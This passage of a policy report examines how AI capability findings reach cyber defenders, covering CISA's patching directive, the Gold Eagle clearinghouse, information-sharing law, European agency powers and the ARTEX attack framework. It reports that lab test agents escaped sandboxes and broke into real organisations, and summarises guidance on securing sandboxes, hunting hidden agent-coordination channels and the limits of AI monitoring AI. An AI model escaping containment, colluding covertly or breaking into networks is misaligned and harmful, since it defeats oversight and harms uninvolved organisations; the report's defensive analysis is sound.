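Tenable also puts every catalogued flaw that gives total control in the three-day group, even if it meets neither of the other criteria. That conflicts with the explanation from Butera, who is the better authority because his agency issued the order. He said flaws with fewer than three of the attributes get more time, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

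For the most dangerous flaws, the agency must also quickly check for signs that an attacker got in before the fix, a step called "forensic triage". Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lays out CISA's recommended timetable, which starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. The agency decides within two hours whether the flaw needs urgent treatment. Within a day it preserves evidence that a restart would erase, then installs the patch. During the second day it looks for intruders, and by the end of the third it writes a report with recommended next steps.

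If the department in the example takes its firewall off the internet, the flaw meets one fewer criterion and the department may get a later deadline. CISA can shorten a deadline by adding a flaw to its catalogue.

#### What a capability warning could change

Test results can change a deadline through the question about automation. Suppose the firewall flaw gives total control of an exposed device, but nobody has exploited it because doing so takes a skilled person several days. The flaw meets two criteria. If CAISI then shows that a downloadable model can do all the work unattended, the flaw meets a third, and the deadline drops to three days.

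CISA wouldn't need a new directive to do this. For each flaw in the industry's public numbering system, it already publishes its answers to every question except the one about exposure. Changing one answer from "no" to "yes" would shorten the deadline for every civilian agency with an exposed copy of the product. This is probably the fastest way to give a capability warning legal force in the United States, but it works only if the testers name a particular flaw.

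It also requires that the attacker be able to automate every step. Kimi K3's results on the Chrome flaws would be a weak basis for changing CISA's answer about any of them, since the model never managed to run code of the attacker's choice. The leading closed models can do that, but an attacker would have to get past a model's safeguards before using it to "automate" an exploit.

FedRAMP, the government's certification programme for cloud services, takes a simpler approach. Under rules described in June (FedRAMP, 2026), providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows otherwise. This treats the general warning about AI as proven. It avoids a lot of testing, but it also makes more flaws urgent, which partly defeats the purpose of ranking them.

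A capability warning may concern attacks that the directive's deadlines do little to prevent. The directive concentrates on systems exposed to the internet, and CISA has said openly that it does not impose the same urgency inside the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) quotes CISA's reason, which is that intruders who are already inside mostly rely on stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which software updates don't fix. The British tests with "The Last Ones", however, begin with the attacker inside the network. If a model gets better at this part of an attack, internal barriers, stronger logins and careful limits on accounts become more valuable, and CISA recommends all of these separately from the directive.

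*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, identifies two more gaps. The directive does not address flaws that have no patch, or the period when attackers are using a flaw that CISA has not yet added to its catalogue. Models that discover flaws by themselves would make both situations more common.

#### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

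Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the new deadlines began to apply on 7 December 2026, and there is little evidence yet of how well agencies are meeting them. CISA had already set a shorter deadline for one emergency. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, although the number of successful break-ins was unclear.

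Butera mainly argues that agencies can act faster on a few flaws if they stop rushing to fix the rest. CISA found that about 1 per cent of the flaws at one large civilian agency needed fixing within three days, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. The proportions will differ at other agencies, and one with many old systems on the internet would have a harder time.

Others doubt that three days is realistic. Federal News Network notes that federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the section of CISA responsible for the catalogue, thinks the new rules make CISA's reasoning clearer but remains "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can patch that quickly. Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Verizon figures cited by CISA lend these doubts some support. Organisations of all kinds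 fully fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose to 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

Agencies must comply by law, but the consequences for not doing so seem mild. The 2021 directive required them to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline. Embarrassment and pressure from OMB may be enough for a department that cares about its reputation, but they can't make up for a shortage of engineers.

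Even an agency that meets the three-day deadline may be too slow to stop some attacks. Tenable claims that attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure, in which case the deadline leaves at least two days of exposure. The company gives no measurements and has a product to sell, so its claim shows that such attacks are plausible but not how common they are. CISA chose three days over one because it believed that agencies could meet the longer deadline. Basing the deadline on what agencies can do is sensible, but attackers may move faster.

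#### Reach beyond the agencies

Butera told reporters that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch", but he encouraged states, utilities and the armed forces to adopt the same practices. CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions, so a small utility only has to work out which of its systems are on the internet.

The directive does not bind contractors directly, but it tells agencies to check whether their contracts need changing. FedRAMP has gone further by making its matching rules mandatory for every certified cloud service from 7 December 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The threat of losing certification gives the government more influence over a private cloud company than CISA has over any water utility, because the cloud company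 wants federal customers and many local water companies have no federal contract to lose.

### Staff, money and leadership

Axios reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April 2026, after the Trump administration spent a year reducing the agency's capacity. The president had also proposed cutting its fiscal year 2027 budget by as much as $707 million, though Congress sets the actual budget. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told lawmakers in April that CISA's resources were "more limited than I would like".

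Andersen was still acting director in September. By April the president's nominee for the permanent job had been awaiting Senate confirmation for more than a year. An acting director can sign directives, as happened in June, but may find it harder to win arguments with other agencies or to plan more than a few months ahead.

Critics of the cuts stress CISA's work with private companies. Jen Easterly, a former director, wrote after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that CISA could play "a critical coordinating role" in bringing the benefits of such models to infrastructure companies. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, argued that meetings with chief executives achieve little unless the government also has people to follow up, talk to the operators and turn the results into policy. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reports both views.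 It also reports a point from Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks, that the equipment that runs a cargo ship or a cell tower is much harder to patch than an ordinary computer. Besides an alert, its owners need someone to help them decide what to do.

The administration wants to divide the work differently. It has given more influence over policy to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who led the government's response to Mythos, and has moved some of CISA's programmes to state and local governments. If others do take over this work, a smaller CISA could focus on federal networks, where its legal powers are strongest. CISA officials have also said that agencies can meet the new deadlines despite the cuts, because ranking flaws by risk saves effort.

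Directive 26-04 gives this position some support, because a depleted CISA produced it within days of the president's order. But writing a directive takes relatively few people, and the agencies that receive it do most of the work to carry it out. Tracing owners, visiting utilities and helping a hospital choose which system to disconnect take many people, and CISA can offer private organisations only these voluntary services. The cuts therefore probably do the most harm where CISA has no power to give orders. A state government might fill the gap for its own water companies if it has the money and staff.

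### Access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 companies and organisations but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA was not among the recipients. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

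The briefing gave CISA a capability warning in the sense used here, but not access to the model. Most organisations with access were using it to search their own networks for flaws that the model could exploit. CISA's lack of access was particularly unfortunate because it has the authority to search every civilian agency's network in this way. CISA is also responsible for advising power companies and banks, and it had to rely on other people's accounts of the model.

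The reasons are unclear. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and several people refused to discuss the model with reporters because of the lawsuit that followed. But the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had access, so the dispute cannot be the whole explanation. Turmoil inside CISA may have slowed its own efforts. At the time, Cairncross and other officials were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

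CISA would not have this problem with an open-weight model, since it could download the model. It would still need computers large enough to run the model and people who know how to test with it, and might have to borrow both from CAISI, which has little to spare.

### Advice for AI developers

Some of CISA's publications on AI help network defenders, but in two from the autumn of 2026 the agency mainly asks AI companies to change what they do.

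On 8 September, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published an advisory on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies had spread their requests over many services to avoid detection. According to MeriTalk, the agencies urged American developers to get better at detecting suspicious accounts and patterns of use, to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with cloud companies and the resellers that provide access to several models.

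These steps could help defenders indirectly. If distillation speeds up the development of Chinese open-weight models, making distillation harder should delay the next model and give hospitals and utilities more time to prepare. It would not affect models whose weights are already public. The second step also carries a risk, because a developer that suspects the wrong customer would deliberately give worse answers to someone who may depend on them, perhaps a security researcher who sends an unusual number of requests.

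The guidance on testing AI agents that CISA, the NSA and CAISI published on 16 October is also voluntary. It followed a summer in which agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into real organisations. It recommends that companies share incident reports, as discussed earlier, and secure their sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments in which they test models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists among the main recommendations that companies use outside tools to check that a model has no access it shouldn't have, and search the environment for hidden notes or channels through which agents could cooperate. Companies should also have a policy for shutting down a test and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart one.

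The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests models, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to do almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read. Following the advice would therefore be expensive. The guidance also recommends independent auditors, and some critics want the companies to hire established cybersecurity firms instead of depending on a few small research groups.

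A water company can do little with this document, though it benefits if fewer test agents escape and attack outsiders. The advice also suits a security firm that downloads an open-weight model to test its capabilities. A downloaded agent can also escape a badly built sandbox, and such a firm may be much smaller than OpenAI and have nobody assigned to watch the sandbox.

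## How findings travel from US agencies to defenders

US agencies have established ways of telling network operators about software flaws and attacks. A test result about a model is neither, so somebody usually has to extract a specific flaw or practical advice from it before operators hear anything. The newest route is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the Trump administration launched on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409.

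### Gold Eagle and VINCE

AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. Testers using Anthropic's Mythos found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. If a dozen companies scan the same open-source program, its two volunteer maintainers may receive twelve reports of one flaw. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run Gold Eagle with companies that join voluntarily. The White House (2026) promised that it would reduce duplicate reports and tell defenders which flaws to fix first.

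CISA opened Gold Eagle to reports in August. The system checks reports and merges duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a secure website where the finder can work with the product's maker. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University built VINCE. The center has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988 and replaced its old email system with VINCE in 2020, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

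Once a case is open, CISA and the product's maker assess the flaw, the maker prepares a fix, and users get time to install it before CISA publishes the details. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA can publish them as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if no fix exists, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

The legal argument for sending capability warnings through the same system relies on a broad reading of "security vulnerability" that Congress is unlikely to have intended. CISA includes AI among the technologies its programme covers, and federal law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". Model weights are arguably software, and the ability to break into networks could facilitate the defeat of security controls.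 But on this reading, a password-guessing program would have a vulnerability simply because it guesses passwords well.

Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency coordinates fixes for flaws "in products and services with the affected vendor(s)". The only vendor of GLM-5.2 is Z.ai, which can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so a patch wouldn't close the case. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's description of Gold Eagle as a system for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". That appears to mean reports of flaws that AI helped to find. The public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't provide for warnings about the AI itself, though a helpful employee might forward one to the right person at CISA.

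Part of a capability finding may still be reportable as an ordinary vulnerability. For example, if a model breaks into a test network through an unknown flaw in a real product, the testers can report that flaw.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Most of the published criticism comes from people at security companies, some of which sell help with the same problem, but their main objection is plausible. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that security teams already had more repairs than they could complete before AI added more. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has more than 1,600 entries, and he points out that federal agencies are missing its deadlines. Sorting flaws better doesn't add engineers or give hospitals more hours when they can safely shut down a system to update it. Gunter Ollmann of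 Cobalt welcomes an end to duplicate scanning but thinks most programmes fail when they try to get a fix to whoever owns the affected system.

Luta Security, which specialises in disclosure programmes, compares a clearinghouse without the capacity to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system". Tyler Fordham of Dark Wolf told TechTarget he worries that raw, automated alerts would exhaust IT teams and that foreign spies would target a central database of flaws. Joshua Copeland of Crescendo told the publication he wants minimum standards of evidence and independent checks on each report.

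CISA checks reports and merges duplicates before opening cases, which should keep most raw alerts from reaching maintainers. In GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, a speaker named Costello argues that people can no longer research flaws, add context and rank the flaws quickly enough without automation. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to the Wiley Rein alert.

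Ranking helps a team that can fix only ten flaws this week, but it doesn't address Krell's point about the shortage of people to fix them. The White House launched Gold Eagle with the government's existing powers and resources. The executive order creates a grant programme, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes it as support for detecting vulnerabilities, so it may add to the backlog. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

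Model testing could improve those decisions and CISA's patching deadlines if CAISI reported which known flaws a free model can exploit without human help.

### Sector centres and CISA's planning group

Many defenders hear from the government through an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership organisation in which companies from one sector exchange warnings. A good ISAC also explains what general guidance means for its members. For example, CISA and its foreign partners published advice for suppliers on setting up vulnerability disclosure programmes. Water utilities mostly buy software instead of making it, so WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* suggested that they check how a supplier handles reported flaws before buying its equipment.

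A capability warning needs the same treatment, because staff at an ISAC are more likely than CAISI's testers to know what systems a typical member runs and how many members have anyone on duty at night. The weakness of this route is that utilities and hospitals don't have to join an ISAC, and the smallest ones may have nobody with time to read its bulletins.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended creating the AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats across all sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. This would put CAISI's testers in regular contact with infrastructure operators, which Gold Eagle does not obviously do. In June 2026 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law still described the AI-ISAC as a recommendation, and it's unclear whether it has opened since.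 The administration may have decided that Gold Eagle makes it unnecessary, although Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws and so has a narrower job.

CISA also has a joint planning group with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. This group is a more natural place for a capability warning because its members can plan for an attack that nobody has carried out yet. For example, CISA could ask cloud companies in the group how they would recognise a customer using a dangerous model. It is unclear how much of this work the group can take on after CISA's staff cuts.

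CISA's incident reporting portal is used only after an attack. On 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed form, which uses a standard vocabulary called MITRE ATT&CK to describe what the attacker did. This lets CISA spot similarities between incidents and warn likely targets, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. CAISI's test results don't belong in the portal, but if CAISI described them in the same vocabulary, CISA could check whether real attacks had begun to resemble them. As of 11 November, reporting was still voluntary for most private organisations because the White House was reviewing CISA's mandatory reporting rule.

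### California's bulletin on Mythos

A state agency has already issued a warning based on a model's capabilities. On 28 April 2026 the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (CAL-CSIC) published *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin for public bodies and their partners. The centre summarised the model's abilities and explained that managers would probably have less time to find and patch exposed systems before someone attacked. It marked the bulletin "TLP: CLEAR", the Traffic Light Protocol category that lets recipients share a document with anyone.

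The centre relied on information from Anthropic, the security companies Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, and Reuters. It did not test the model itself or guarantee that the information was complete or accurate. Relying on outside sources seems reasonable for a state office without access to Mythos. Waiting for an independent test could have taken months, and most of the recommended steps were worth taking even if Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities.

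The centre advised organisations to immediately require stronger logins, change default passwords, protect administrator accounts and remote access, and take unnecessary administrative pages off the public internet. Over the next 30 to 90 days, it recommended that they patch critical flaws faster, divide their networks to limit an intruder's movement, and check their dependence on outside IT providers. Its long-term recommendations are less useful to small organisations, since a hospital with two IT staff, for example, probably can't "build or source vulnerability operations capability".

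States can also offer more than advice. Governor Gavin Newsom announced California's AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August to help find flaws, harden networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure. If the program sends people, it could do more for that hospital than a second bulletin. New York's Department of Financial Services has advised the companies it regulates to reconsider how quickly they find and fix flaws in light of the latest models. Companies may take this advice more seriously than a CISA alert because the department supervises them.

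### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies share more readily if they know that a warning won't lead to a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency) protects them when they share certain information about cyber threats with the government or each other. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the main protections include immunity from some antitrust claims, exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and continued trade secret rights in what companies share. The law firm adds that the act removes uncertainty for companies that take part in ISACs.

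The act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It originally expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown. It lapsed again briefly after 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill provided the latest extension, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

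Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has instead put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill. Its version would also add a definition of AI to the act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The coalition of 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support the House version. In July, the Senate had voted 50–46 on starting its own debate, short of the 60 votes needed.

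Another lapse of the act would hurt Gold Eagle in particular. Industry groups told House leaders in a July letter, quoted by Federal News Network, that the administration considered the programme "fundamentally at risk" without the act's protections. Companies could still report flaws after a lapse, but cautious lawyers would first want a contract with similar protections, which takes time to negotiate.

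#### Whether a finding about a model qualifies

The act's protections cover "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which detect or reduce a threat. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control and, as a catch-all, other attributes of a "cybersecurity threat". LegalFix's *§ 1501. Definitions* reproduces the definition of that term, which covers an action on or through a computer system that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data.

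A model's capability isn't an action. A test run is an action, but the owner of the cyber range has authorised it. A company could argue that criminals will probably use the model and that the test results describe an attribute of their future attacks. The phrase "may result in" gives this argument some support, but a careful lawyer would hesitate to rely on it. Some parts of a typical finding would probably qualify more clearly than others.

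| Part of the finding | Protected under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015? |
|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw in a named product | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
| A record of how the model got past a security control | Probably, as a method of defeating one |
| The model's success rate and cost per attempt | Doubtful |
| The extra training that made the model more dangerous | Doubtful |
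| Advice on what operators should change | Probably, as a defensive measure |

Without the doubtful items, the report wouldn't be a capability warning. A developer could improve its position by sending them in the same document as the test-run records and explaining why readers need them to understand the records. Congress could remove the doubt by adding tested model capabilities to the list of indicators. Defining AI, as the House bill would, probably isn't enough.

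The definition matters most for companies that send information. CISA has separate authority to share analysis and warnings, so the definition doesn't stop it from alerting the public. A gap in the act is therefore more likely to keep a finding from reaching CISA than to keep CISA from publishing it.

### What can stop a finding

#### Classification

Results from the NSA's classified testing process can't go to hospital staff who lack security clearances. Officials can write an unclassified summary that gives the advice without describing the test, but someone has to approve it. When a model's weights are open, CAISI can often avoid the problem by running a similar test on an unclassified range and sharing what it finds.

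#### Confidentiality

A developer may give CAISI records on condition that CAISI doesn't share them. Confidentiality was also a problem for Gold Eagle at its launch, when National Law Review found no official guidance on how the government would protect companies' submissions. The publication considered the choice of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center, somewhat reassuring. As a federally funded research centre, the institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies, so a company can report a flaw to it with less fear of helping a rival.

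Confidentiality should rarely block an entire warning about an open-weight model, since CAISI can publish its own test results and withhold the developer's training data. Warning defenders is harder when a model becomes dangerous only after a modification that the developer described in confidence. CAISI would then have to find a similar modification itself or persuade the developer to allow a summary.

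#### Advertising the model to attackers

If a warning names a model, criminals learn which one to download. California's officials could name Mythos with little risk because most criminals couldn't get it, though according to the bulletin three people had gained unauthorised access. Naming a free model is riskier, unless public benchmarks already show that it is good at hacking.

When a model has been modified in an unfamiliar way, hiding the method matters more than hiding the model's name. CISA could publish the weaknesses that the modified model exploits without describing how it was made. Hospitals don't need to know what the extra training involved. Cloud companies may need more detail to recognise customers who are using the modified model, and CISA could share that detail privately with a small number of them.

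#### Unclear ownership

CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the National Cyber Director all have some responsibility for AI and cybersecurity. None of them clearly has the job of deciding whether to send hospitals a finding about a published model, and each could reasonably expect another to do it.

The Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, and it may settle how US agencies pass findings to defenders. Its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. It has 120 days to produce recommendations, which gives it until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement on 4 October. The White House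 may then extend it or move its work elsewhere.

Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is strange because CISA has worked with the same infrastructure operators for years and runs the platform that handles their vulnerability reports. Officials may still involve it informally. If they don't, the task force could recommend a reporting system without hearing from the people who would have to turn its reports into advice. A temporary body can decide who should be responsible for a problem, but it is badly suited to taking on that responsibility itself because hospitals and developers need to know whom to call after February.

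*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends a larger role for CISA. The agency would design a system for tracking breaches and identifying similar attacks, then hand the routine work to a new federally funded research centre. CSIS also recommends that developers, agencies, academics and nonprofit groups take part in reviews of models after release. These reviews would provide a place to report findings about published weights, which Gold Eagle does not. But CSIS describes them as informal, so someone would still need the authority to issue a warning when a discussion raised concerns.

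### A hypothetical case

This case and its messages are invented. An American developer publishes a model in October. In December, its staff discover that a retrained copy can complete a cyber range that the published version could not. The developer decides to tell CAISI.

> We published version 1.0 of this model in October. Our staff have since retrained a copy with about $3,000 of computing time. The copy completed an attack on a simulated office network of 25 machines in 6 of 20 attempts, and each attempt cost about $60. Version 1.0 failed in all 20 of its attempts. The network had automatic security software, but nobody was watching for alarms. Every success depended on outdated remote-access equipment and on administrator passwords shared between machines. The copy found no new flaws in any product. We have not released it, and we don't know whether anyone else has made one. We will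 give you the copy, the training data and records of all the attempts if you keep them confidential.

This is a good report, but it leaves out the failed attempts. If the staff tried thirty kinds of retraining and only one worked, an outsider may take a while to find it, but if their first attempt worked, criminals may already have done the same. CAISI should ask how many methods the staff tried, since the answer affects how quickly defenders need to act. It should also ask for permission to share the records with CISA, because a promise of confidentiality made now may be hard to undo later.

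Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 54 per cent. Even at 12 per cent, an attacker who tries five times has about a 47 per cent chance of getting in.

CAISI repeats the test on its own range and gets five successes in 20. It then sends CISA a summary.

> CAISI has confirmed that a cheaply modified version of a public open-weight model can break into a simulated office network without human help. It succeeded in about a quarter of our attempts, against a network with no human defenders. Success depended on outdated remote-access equipment and shared administrator passwords. We have no evidence that attackers are using such a model.

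CISA now has a confirmed finding, but it has lost the retrained copy and the records of the attempts. With the copy, its staff could have checked federal agencies' networks for the same weaknesses. The records might have shown what the model's activity looks like in a security log, which would help hospitals and utilities notice an intrusion. Without the records, CISA can't tell defenders what to search for. It also can't open a case in VINCE, because the finding contains no new flaw and no vendor could fix the problem. Its best option is probably a public bulletin on remote access, which it could ask the health sector's ISAC and state agencies to pass on.

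By the time the warning reaches a rural hospital, it should look quite different.

> Criminals may soon be able to use free AI models to break into small office networks. This week, list every device that lets staff or suppliers connect from outside. Update each device, or switch it off if nobody needs it. Require a second login step for remote access, and give each machine its own administrator password. Keep a backup of patient records that nobody can reach from your network. If another company manages your computers, send it this notice and ask for a date when it will finish. CISA can scan your internet-facing systems for free.

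The warning leaves out the model's name and the number of machines in the simulation, which the hospital doesn't need, but also the evidence that it is more urgent than last month's. One more sentence could help: "In government tests, each attempt cost about $60 and roughly one in four succeeded." The IT manager could show that to the hospital's director when asking for money to replace a device that its maker no longer updates. The sentence would tell an attacker little, since anyone with the model could run the test.

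## What other national cyber agencies can do, and the alerts of November 2026

In November 2026, cyber agencies in six countries published alerts about intruders who use AI agents to break into networks. Some of these agencies can order private companies to fix their systems and others can only advise them, but the alerts contained only advice. When the alerts came out, attackers had already spent weeks breaking into banks, companies and government departments.

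### Powers outside the United States

Suppose UK AISI finds that an open-weight model can break into small business networks unaided, and tells other agencies in Britain and Europe before anyone has used it that way.

Britain's NCSC could publish the finding, including the model's name. The centre is part of GCHQ, whose legal functions include advising organisations and the public on how to protect information. It has already named a supplier, Kaspersky, in a December 2017 warning to government departments about Russian antivirus software. It advised them against Russian suppliers wherever Russian access to the data would endanger national security. But the NCSC can't make a company follow its advice, and enforcement falls to the regulators of sectors such as energy and health.

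#### Germany's product warnings

Under the BSI Act, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a more formal power to warn the public about security gaps in products. It can name the product and its maker if there are sufficient indications of a danger to IT security. It normally has to tell the maker first, and it must publish a correction if the information turns out to be wrong.

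On 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI used this power to advise against Kaspersky's antivirus software. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and a constant connection to its maker's servers. The BSI feared that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to attack its customers, or could misuse the software without the company's knowledge.

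Kaspersky asked the courts to stop the warning and argued that the BSI had acted for political reasons. The Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia ruled against the company on 28 April 2022. It read "security gap" broadly enough to cover antivirus software whose maker might no longer be trustworthy, and it did not require proof that anyone had misused the software. The ruling was on interim relief, so it is a weaker precedent than a final judgment.

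The ruling would help the BSI issue a capability warning, because it suggests that the agency need not wait for a victim. But the power to issue product warnings is poorly suited to AI models. Kaspersky's customers could protect themselves by uninstalling the product, whereas an open-weight model that is good at hacking mainly endangers people who have never downloaded it. The BSI could probably still name the model, perhaps in ordinary security advice instead of a formal product warning. If the developer sued, it could argue, as Kaspersky could not, that its product is safe for the people who use it.

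#### The European Union's response teams

Every EU member state must have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT, another name for a CERT). These teams exchange information through the CSIRTs Network, which also includes CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions. The network has no authority over companies, but a team that received UK AISI's finding could share it with every other member state the same day. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, the national teams also issue early warnings and may scan publicly reachable systems for weaknesses. National law determines whether a team could name the model in public.

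NIS2 also lets national supervisors give binding instructions to important private operators, such as large hospitals and energy companies, including instructions to take measures that prevent an incident. CISA lacks this power. The BSI, Germany's main supervisor, could order the water company with the unpatched firewall to install the update if the company were German and large enough to fall under the rules. The rules leave out most organisations with fewer than 50 staff, which are often the least able to respond to a warning.

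#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Under the act's timetable, this duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

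UK AISI's finding would not trigger this duty, because the model has no flaw that anyone is exploiting, but the duty could apply to the products the model attacks. If an AI agent broke into a company through a flaw in its firewall, the firewall's maker would have to warn the authorities within a day of learning of it. European agencies might then hear about AI-assisted attacks sooner. They would still miss attacks that rely on stolen passwords, because these involve no flaw in a product. Stolen passwords played a large part in the attacks of autumn 2026.

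### From the June statement to ARTEX

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published something close to a capability warning. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, and quotes them as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The signatories included CISA's acting director and the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate.

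The statement blamed old systems, slow patching, unnecessary internet connections, weak login controls and a lack of incident planning. It urged leaders to get the basics right. The advice was sound and the forecast proved accurate, but the warning was too general for a hospital to know which of its systems attackers would try first.

Signs that the forecast was right appeared within weeks. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that a single hacker had used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiations with the victim. UK AISI's July study found that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reported that a Chinese engineer published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July.

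ARTEX is an agentic offensive framework made for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The operator sets a goal, one agent plans the work, and other agents carry it out with ordinary security tools. ARTEX has no model of its own. Operators can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi, as Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained*.

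The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people had already copied it, and nobody can recall the copies, as with open weights. By late November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed to own ARTEX and began selling a paid version. Microsoft has not linked ThreatBook to any attacks.

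### Who used the frameworks

The table lists the attacks with the clearest attribution. Most details come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, and the last row comes from Kiến Thức.

| Target | Attacker | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
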